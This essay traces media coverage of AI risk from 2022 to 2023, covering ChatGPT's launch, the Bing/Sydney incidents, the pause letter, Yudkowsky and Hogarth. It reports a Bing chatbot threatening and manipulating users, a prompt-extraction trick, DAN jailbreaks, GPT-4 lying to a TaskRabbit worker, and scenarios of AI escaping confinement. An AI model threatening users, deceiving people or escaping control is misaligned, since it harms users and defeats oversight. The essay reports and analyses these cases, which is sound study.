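On 3 December Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that "We are not far from dangerously strong AI" (Fortune, 2022). *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* (2022) called Altman's response qualified agreement. He accepted that dangerously strong AI was close if that meant, for example, an AI that posed a huge cybersecurity risk. Both men were talking about AI that did not exist yet, but Musk put his two sentences side by side, so a reader could easily apply the second to ChatGPT.

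Two days later, an Axios headline also used Musk's first phrase, "scary good", which is an ordinary idiom for "very good". *New AI chatbot is scary good* (2022) raised the everyday concerns that teachers and bosses would struggle to tell who had done a piece of work, and that everyone would find it harder to separate truth from fiction.

Many people were delighted with ChatGPT in its first week. Gizmodo describes a popular post in which ChatGPT explained, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a video recorder. Thomas Ptacek, who had shared it, wrote that he could not be cynical about a technology that could do this. Other writers were unimpressed. Vice's *Everybody Please Calm Down About ChatGPT* quoted Ian Bogost's article in *The Atlantic*, "ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think", in which he treated the program as little more than entertainment.

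OpenAI's warning about false answers reached the public, often through journalists. In January Nitasha Tiku, who had broken the LaMDA story, said in *What's Up With the Hype Around ChatGPT?*, a broadcast of the radio programme On the Media, that "there's really no warning light that goes off" when an answer is badly wrong. She also complained of hype from people with a financial stake in the technology and was alarmed that some of them were recommending chatbots for therapy.

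ChatGPT gained its first million users in about five days, according to Fortune (2023). The bank UBS then estimated that 100 million people had used it in January, about 13 million of them on an average day, and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The estimate relied on web-traffic data from the company Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). These figures indicate how many people were curious about ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many believed its answers.

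The growth surprised OpenAI. Altman said in January that developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. Greg Brockman, another founder, told *Forbes* that "None of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT, as Futurism reported. The main novelty for the public was that anyone could talk to the model. The LaMDA researchers had predicted in January 2022 that people would respond strongly to machine conversation, and OpenAI seems to have underestimated that response.

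OpenAI's website may have encouraged trust in ChatGPT's answers, but its slogan "Ask me anything" is weak evidence that the company promised an all-knowing chatbot. *Ask Me Anything* takes its title from a ChatGPT landing page with that slogan, which Bareis reads as presenting the chatbot as all-knowing. However, his picture of the page is from 2023. A screenshot in *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article about the first reactions to ChatGPT, shows an opening screen that lists examples, capabilities and limitations. The phrase is also a common invitation to online question sessions, whose hosts aren't expected to know everything. Still, it was a careless choice for a program that OpenAI's chief executive advised people not to use for facts.

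### God In A Box

In early December 2022 the Indian entrepreneur Varun Mayya launched God In A Box, a GPT-3.5 chatbot that people could message on WhatsApp, and promised something close to an oracle. The bot cleared the conversation after ten minutes without a message. BreezyScroll's *'God In a Box' brings OpenAI's ChatGPT to WhatsApp* (2022) listed a price of $9 a month, a limit of three messages every ten minutes, and a trial key for people who shared Mayya's announcement on Twitter. Gupta's *Send a Hello To 'God In A Box'* instead listed ten free messages, followed by a plan from $6 a month. Mayya claimed to be gaining a thousand users an hour.

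The *God In A Box* page on Product Hunt advertised "instant access to God-level advice" on subjects from wound care to philosophy. Mayya wrote that customers had told him how powerful it was to have a lawyer, a doctor and an "all-knowing friend" in their pockets. That same month, Altman was telling people not to rely on ChatGPT, which used the same family of models. Relying on such a model for wound care is risky because a fluent wrong answer can injure someone.

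Bostrom and Yudkowsky had imagined a box that protects people from the mind inside it. Mayya used the phrase to sell access to another company's model through a messaging app, and did not suggest that the model was dangerous. Some reviewers objected to the name because they found it offensive.

Mayya's chatbot is the only clear case between 2019 and 2023 of the exact phrase being used for a language model, though a thorough search of social media might find others. Journalists and researchers tended to use other images. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said on a podcast in December 2022 that AI researchers in Silicon Valley talked about the coming GPT-4 "like it's magic".

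### Altman's two remarks of January 2023

On 12 January 2023, Altman answered questions at a San Francisco event for investors. The transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), includes two remarks that soon appeared in headlines.

Rumours about GPT-4 had circulated for six months, along with a popular chart comparing it with its predecessor. Altman said the chart was wrong. "People are begging to be disappointed. And they will be," he said. They seemed to expect artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI didn't have.

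Later an audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy. The bad case, which he thought was important to mention, was "lights out for all of us". He immediately added that in the short term he was more worried about someone accidentally misusing a very powerful system, and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they described what AGI would be like. But he also said that the importance of safety work was impossible to overstate, and that he wanted much more of it.

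By 19 January, the remark about GPT-4 was in the headline of a story that the Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* (2023) reposted. Jackson's *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario* (2023) quoted "lights out" on 25 January, and Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023) quoted it the next day. Nobody seems to have measured which remark reached more people, but "lights out" was repeated for longer. It needs no explanation, whereas the other remark was out of date as soon as GPT-4 appeared in March.

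Bove's headline was fair, since it kept the condition "If it goes badly" and mentioned the hopeful case too. However, the article left out what Altman said next, when he rejected the picture of a machine turning evil. The press made his warning vaguer but did not invent the idea that AI might kill everyone. Altman said so himself, in front of an audience, when he was already one of the best-known people in the industry.

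### Bing's threats

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February, the day after Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Bing's chatbot could search the web and ran on a newer OpenAI model, which Microsoft identified in March as GPT-4. At the January event, Altman had said that OpenAI would release its technology "much more slowly than people would like" and bring out GPT-4 when it was confident of doing so safely. Less than four weeks later, Microsoft invited the public to test GPT-4 under the Bing name.

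*Bing* (2023), by the programmer Simon Willison, collected the chatbot's early factual errors and the stranger faults that followed. Dmitri Brereton checked Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had invented many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. When a user later asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that his phone might have a virus, and invited him to apologise. "You have not been a good user," it wrote. "I have been a good Bing." When another user pointed out that it could not remember earlier conversations, it produced a long lament that included the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

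Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer, got the Bing chatbot to print its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. The instructions used Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, Sydney. He later asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. It searched the web, found his posts and called him a potential threat. It said its rules were more important, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first."

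Most of the reply came from text the model had been given. Von Hagen's question had already presented the chatbot's rules and his safety as in conflict. The chatbot's instructions included the phrase "confidential and permanent", which it used to describe its rules, and a list of harmless alternatives, which it repeated almost word for word. The instructions also stated that Sydney's "action is limited to the chat box". It could run searches, but it had no way to carry out its threat to report von Hagen to the authorities.

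Reporters had similar experiences. According to The Week's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is saying it wants to be human*, the chatbot threatened to expose journalists at the Associated Press for spreading falsehoods about it. When a reporter at *The Verge* asked for scandalous gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot claimed to have taken control of its developers' webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*.

### Kevin Roose's conversation

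Roose had seen some of these screenshots and wanted to find the chatbot's limits. He told The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild and Why AI Could Be the Story* (2023) that he talked to it for about two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. The *Times* published the roughly 10,000-word transcript on 16 February, under a headline that quoted the chatbot's words about wanting to be alive, and put the story on its front page.

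Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the part of the personality that people hide. Its answers as that hypothetical self included breaking its rules, creating a deadly virus, making people argue until they killed each other, and stealing nuclear codes. LBC's *Rogue AI chatbot declares love for user* (2023) opened by saying that the chatbot "went rogue", and explained two sentences later that Roose had tricked the program into this by asking it to play a part. The headline didn't mention the role-play, so people who read only the headline could have thought the chatbot had acted unprompted.

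The chatbot's declarations of love are harder to blame on Roose's questions, because they continued after he tried to change the subject. The chatbot told him repeatedly that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a detailed list of things to consider and then went back to "I just want to love you", according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Microsoft clearly did not intend its search engine to do this.

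The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reported that some people had decided the program was sentient, and mentioned Lemoine's similar belief about LaMDA. Roose did not claim that the program was sentient, but the technology newsletter Pirate Wires ridiculed him in "It's a chat bot, Kevin" and complained that his story did not teach readers how such models work or what they can do.

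### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published its account, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on 15 February, the day before Roose's story. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

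This fits how language models work, since a model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. After an hour of messages declaring love, another such message is a likely continuation, and a short exchange about rakes does little to change that. Microsoft's instructions also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

The explanation does not cover every case. The argument about *Avatar* lasted only about a dozen messages. The threat to von Hagen probably came in the first reply, because it began with "this is Bing", and the chatbot had hidden instructions to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. Willison guessed from the leaked text that Microsoft had relied on written instructions and skipped the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT better behaved. This would explain early failures as well as late ones.

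Fortune covered this in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023). The rest of the headline gave the reason that the bot "gets emotional" when it works too long. Microsoft had written about confusion and tone, but the headline presented a fault in processing long texts as an emotional reaction to overwork.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that only about one per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six per session and 60 per day and said it planned to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The cap was a sensible emergency measure, but it only shortened conversations and did not fix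 the model.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, told NPR that the company did not regret the release, because a company can find only so many of these problems in a laboratory. That is true in general, but Microsoft could have learned about this one before the launch. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023), whose title quotes one of Sydney's messages, reported that the chatbot had already rattled users in earlier tests.

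### What safety researchers made of it

Newspapers presented the Bing chatbot as a machine that wanted to be free, while safety researchers who worked on misalignment were more interested in how the product had reached the public. One of these researchers, Evan Hubinger, posted a collection of examples on 15 February titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". He was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have trained the model, since many of its failures were new or were worse than ChatGPT's.

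Competition was the obvious explanation for the haste. Willison observed that Microsoft and Google had been very cautious and had held back much of their AI research for years, but now seemed to be in an arms race. Bareis quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who was then at Google, as later telling the *Times* that once Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing, Google could not simply let it take over the search business.

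Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year on safety research at OpenAI, heard from many people who wanted the whole project stopped. He sets out their argument in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. OpenAI had worked hard to make ChatGPT refuse bad requests, but users could get around this by telling it to play an unrestricted character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". They asked what hope the company had of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7 if it could not control this model. They also argued that even a later model with no destructive aims might help someone build a biological weapon. Most of those who wrote to him were angry that OpenAI had started a race with Google.

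Aaronson disagreed, at least for the time being. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and the worst harms so far were problems such as cheating on essays and emotional distress. He worried that researchers would be "crying wolf" if they called every rude reply a dangerous alignment failure, and that the public would soon stop listening. He wanted to keep the term for cases in which someone was actually harmed or got help with fraud or propaganda. He was not complacent about the distant future. He admitted that he might accept a risk of up to two per cent of existential catastrophe for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

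Aaronson was right about the word "dangerous", but his rule would exclude too much. Airlines investigate near misses to prevent crashes, and a chatbot's threats against its users are evidence of poor control even if it can't carry them out. He also found it hard to see how critics could call GPT a glorified autocomplete and still want it shut down. The two views are compatible because a product that works badly can hurt people who trust it, as Bender and Gebru had argued in "Stochastic Parrots".

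Other writers focused on where the words came from. Willison insisted that Bing was predicting the next piece of text after absorbing too much bad science fiction, not having an existential crisis. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which a performer accepts and builds on whatever the partner proposes. This comparison best explains the shadow self and leaves little reason to think that Sydney wanted to escape.

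It is compatible with Hubinger's complaint, because a program can imitate a jealous lover without feeling anything and still behave in a way that its developers did not intend and could not reliably prevent. How much this matters depends on what the program can do besides write. Microsoft listed booking flights and sending email among the features that Bing's early users had requested. An imitated threat in the chat box was only unpleasant text, but a chatbot with access to email could have sent it to von Hagen's university.

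## The pause letter and "God-like AI", March and April 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft had put it into Bing. Over the next month, three warnings that AI might end human control of the world, or human life, reached a mass audience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too little, because superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Then, in the *Financial Times*, the investor Ian Hogarth described a race to build "God-like AI".

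Reporters did not have to invent the frightening language this time, but they often dropped the conditions and practical requests that went with it.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Very few companies could train such a system, and everyone else could have carried on. The letter stated that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general".

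During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard nobody knew how to meet for a large language model. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

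OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The institute quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now."

The weakest part of the request was its threshold. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the total computation used in training was a good measure of power, so a pause could apply above a set amount. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, and outsiders could not have checked compliance without it. The institute also admitted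 that its wider proposals would take longer than six months.

Its staff had written the letter after consulting the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk was the most famous of them, and his foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, said Musk had no part in the drafting.

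### The four questions

In its best-known passage, the letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs. It then asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation.

The words "might eventually" place the replacement of humanity in the future, but another sentence is less careful. It describes laboratories racing to "develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. Laboratories can only deploy systems that exist, so this sentence calls existing chatbots minds. The institute chose that word itself, and a reader could reasonably think the letter was about a dangerous mind that somebody had already built.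 However, the main text never mentions extinction, and it ends with the prospect of "a flourishing future with AI".

Some early reports described the letter well. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) covered its proposals on liability, research funding and new regulators. Reuters first described the letter as demanding "an urgent pause in research", which is too broad, but soon explained that the pause would apply only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* was less accurate. It said the institute wanted "an immediate halt to AI development", which the letter expressly denied, and illustrated this with the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control.

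By the end of May, accounts of the letter had become slightly less accurate even than before. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, recalled that the signatories had warned about "potentially catastrophic effects on society". They had used those words about other technologies on which society had "hit pause", such as human cloning. The distortion was small, because the comparison does imply that AI belongs in the same group.

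Some AI coverage that spring focused more on AI's abilities than on fear. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined 55 articles that mentioned ChatGPT and touched on education, published up to 20 May 2023 in *The Economist* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. She found the overwhelming scope of AI's abilities as a theme in 27 articles, and vulnerability, fear or existential risk in 19. The fearful theme appeared in 17 of the 44 *Globe and Mail* articles and 2 of the 11 from *The Economist*. Her category combines extinction with much milder anxieties, and articles chosen for their links to education may be calmer than other AI coverage.

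Someone shared the letter on social media before the agreed time, and pranksters signed it with other people's names, including those of Yann LeCun, who opposed it, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began checking names more carefully. Its page now lists 31,810 signatures.

### Why experts signed

Those 31,810 signatures did not necessarily all reflect a belief that AI threatens humanity. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, tested this by asking early signatories for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

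Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the leading names would attract attention. Another signatory admitted not reading the whole letter.

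Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, signed because he thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious when competition was pushing them to hurry. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, since he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Other signers wanted the public to take notice.

They worried mostly about harms that were already happening or could happen soon. Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us", but he expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Camilo Rojas of MIT disliked products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Several mentioned lost jobs, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of the poorly paid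 workers who moderate online content. James Koppel, a software specialist, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that even a one per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

Struckman and Kupiec concluded that a large majority of their contributors did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. *Wired* reported the study, and MIT News quoted its summary that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity".

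The students who wrote the study, for a university course, acknowledged that it was small. About a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and MIT was overrepresented. The interviewees also approved how the students presented them. By then the letter had been controversial for some weeks, and an academic might well have preferred to stress ordinary concerns. The results therefore don't establish what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence of that fear.

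The *Wired* summary could also make the signatories sound calmer than they were. Rosman thought people might get only one chance to handle AI correctly. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist based in Sweden, called it extremely dangerous to build systems too complex to understand and control. Vardi and MIT's Phillip Isola both raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. All four took loss of control seriously, but they did not expect a machine to exterminate them.

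No leading laboratory announced a pause. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed another open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

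### Yudkowsky's call to shut it down

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger. If anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance.

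His concern was AI smarter than people. He did not predict that GPT-4 would kill anyone, but he thought a laboratory could cross the critical threshold without noticing. He argued that developers did not understand the huge arrays of numbers inside their systems, and that nobody knew how to make an AI care about human beings. An AI that did not care would have no reason to spare people whose atoms it could use for something else. It would not stay confined to computers for long, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superhuman AI.

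Yudkowsky thought the necessary research might take thirty years or more, and he saw no serious plan for doing it. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and he thought this plan should make any sensible person panic.

The argument is weakest where it moves from ignorance to near certainty. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI care about people, building one is plainly reckless. But it doesn't follow that the AI would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, or that it would become strong enough to defeat everyone before people had learned of the danger from smaller failures. In the article, Yudkowsky supports these steps mainly with comparisons, such as the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. The comparisons illustrate facing a vastly superior opponent, but don't show that such an opponent would arise or be hostile. He had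 argued for both claims at much greater length elsewhere.

His proposals depend on his near certainty. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

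Whether bombing a data centre could be justified depends heavily on the probability that it would otherwise cause extinction. For a rough calculation, suppose that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and that a strike would certainly stop a data centre from killing everyone. The strike would then save lives on average if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than twice the chance that the data centre would have caused extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent could justify almost any strike. If the chance is one in a thousand, the acceptable added risk of war is at most one in five hundred, and a person with that estimate would probably think bombing a nuclear power far riskier. So people who rejected Yudkowsky's forecast had good reason to find his policy appalling, and he could accept their reasoning while disagreeing about the forecast.

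Some critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes. He denied it in a note dated 31 March, and his text supports the denial. He had proposed conventional bombing, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation, but not a nuclear first strike. He compared the idea to Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor, though he acknowledged that an alliance prepared to strike countries outside its treaty would be extraordinary. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

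The article reached the White House within a day. At a press briefing, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the line about everyone on Earth dying and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She replied with a laugh, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something" (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). The *Independent* headlined its story *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

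Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described the subject as a "robot apocalypse" and the end of life "at the hands of self-aware machines". Yudkowsky had warned of an apocalypse, but Mediaite added the robots and the self-awareness. He had written that the danger did not depend on whether an AI was conscious, and that current systems were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness. The phrase "Shut it all down" in *TIME*'s headline was his own, and he repeats it throughout the article.

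People who shared many of his concerns were divided too. On a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, one reader compared the scene at the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the public ignores an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes.

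### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They objected most to the phrase "powerful digital minds" and repeated their 2021 warning about people who see a mind behind fluent text.

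They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They thought this led the institute to ignore three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants under automated surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who filter violent or abusive output.

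Gebru and Bender were right about "digital minds", as Lemoine's case had shown. The letter's footnotes also give some support to the charge of hype. For its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the institute cited a paper by Microsoft researchers and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, both from companies selling the product. Neither source was good evidence that GPT-4 was a mind, but the claim about general tasks was accurate despite where the evidence came from. GPT-4 did pass difficult professional examinations, the institute wrote only that systems were "becoming" competitive, and later models have borne the claim out.

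The statement goes too far in saying the letter addressed none of the existing harms. The first of the letter's four questions is about propaganda, and the letter said decisions on those questions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval. It also proposed watermarks and a way to track leaked models. It did leave out exploited workers and stolen data.

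Sarah Myers West, the managing director of a research group on AI and society, made a more practical objection in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She thought hypothetical, long-term risks were distracting people from the regulation and enforcement they needed immediately. The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were not mutually exclusive, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI. That reply answers the accusation of indifference, but settling whether the letter took attention away from other problems would require evidence about what lawmakers and journalists would otherwise have done. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that at least some of the attention went to those problems too, since many signatories used the occasion to talk about jobs,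 fraud and concentrated power. Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed, but some of those professionals shared their concerns.

In the dispute over the letter's citations, Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone only meant claiming that they endorsed that particular sentence. But the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" for the claim that research has shown the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and the paper was a poor choice of evidence because it argues that language models do not understand anything. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the letter's citation of her work, which argued that existing AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. Dan Hendrycks, who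 directed the Center for AI Safety and whom the letter also cited, stood by it and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

The press simplified this reply as well. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put the single word "Fearmongering" in its headline, although the article quoted the sentence in which the four researchers agreed with some of the recommendations. Critics of the institute also found religious ideas in its outlook. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres said that longtermists had promoted AGI as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity", then panicked when companies tried to build it.

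### Hogarth's "God-like AI"

Ian Hogarth spread that religious language most widely. He had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups, held a small stake in Anthropic and had signed the pause letter. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) begins with a dinner in London where he asked a researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher said. Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old and became angry that a few private companies could make such decisions for everyone.

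He chose the term because he thought "a three-letter acronym" did not convey how enormous AGI would be. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He added, "To be clear, we are not here yet." Two sentences later he wrote that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

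The definition has a flaw that affects the whole essay. Hogarth had said earlier that AGI usually means a computer that can generate new scientific knowledge and do any task that humans can. Such a computer need not be able to transform the world by itself. By renaming AGI "God-like AI", he made the companies' stated goal sound like superintelligence. He later acknowledged that much of the debate depended on whether AGI would be God-like "or merely 'human level'", but he had already used the grander term for what DeepMind and OpenAI were building.

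Hogarth also used the phrase "God-like AI" when describing the views of people who had not used it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had talked about AGI helping to cure diseases, and Hogarth described this as a future "made possible by God-like AI". He reported that the statement from Gebru's institute had described "existentially dangerous God-like AI" as hype. The statement mentions "powerful digital minds" but does not call them God-like. Someone who knew the debate only from Hogarth's essay could think that all sides were arguing about God-like AI.

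Some of the people Hogarth quoted had used religious images themselves. The Go champion Ke Jie said in 2017 that DeepMind's program had become "like a god of Go", referring to its skill at one game. Gebru had said in a recent talk, "Don't attempt to build a God." She was criticising the ambition, and recommended systems with a well-defined purpose instead. Hogarth noted that many alignment researchers had been arguing for much the same thing.

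Most of the other warnings came from inside the industry. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century". Hogarth also repeated Altman's "lights out" remark from January and quoted Geoffrey Hinton as telling CBS News that human extinction by a misaligned AI was "not inconceivable". Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio, who signed the pause letter, and LeCun, who mocked it.

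Hogarth's figures on safety research are more informative than his terminology. He and a colleague counted fewer than 100 people who worked on alignment at the main AGI laboratories in 2021. These people made up about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. His example of a deceptive machine is weaker. During safety tests, GPT-4 told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers had told it to get the worker's help, so the test shows that GPT-4 could lie in pursuit of a task, but not that it had a plan of its own.

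One of Hogarth's proposals resembles the old idea of keeping a superintelligence in a box. On "The Island", as he called it, experts would try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Attempting this anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave until the experts had proved it safe. He compared the organisation to Cern, the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly. He did not discuss whether such an AI could persuade people to let it out.

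The phrase "God-like AI" in the headline was Hogarth's own, and he used it throughout the essay. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended the essay the next day under the same title and quoted the sentence about the destruction of the human race. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, one reader complained that the term was sensationalist and gave critics an easy target. Another defended it as a short way of describing powers traditionally associated with gods. The complaint seems stronger, because Hogarth could have used "superintelligent", a word he included in his definition.

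A column reposted by Today in the Markets repeated Hogarth's practical suggestions that legislators question the heads of AI laboratories under oath and that governments set up an international body like Cern. In June 2023 the British government appointed him to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which examined the safety of advanced AI. His warning probably helped make him a candidate, but ministers did not adopt his vocabulary, and that September they renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

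## The extinction statement and the charge that fear was marketing, May to October 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 had few signatures from the leading AI laboratories. But on 30 May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies were racing to build the technology they were warning about. Critics soon suggested that the companies might be advertising how powerful their products were, seeking rules that would hold back rivals, or hoping that talk of the future would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Critics had made a similar charge against OpenAI alone when they called its handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt.

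### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make large language models possible, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He had joined the company in 2013, when it bought his start-up for $44 million. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it, and that he found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from doing so. According to CNN, he also expected AI to eliminate jobs and feared that many people would "not be able to know what is true anymore".

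These worries were familiar, but Hinton had also changed his mind about when machines would become smarter than people. He used to think this was at least 30 to 50 years away. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. As recently as 2021, he had told graduating students in Mumbai that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off".

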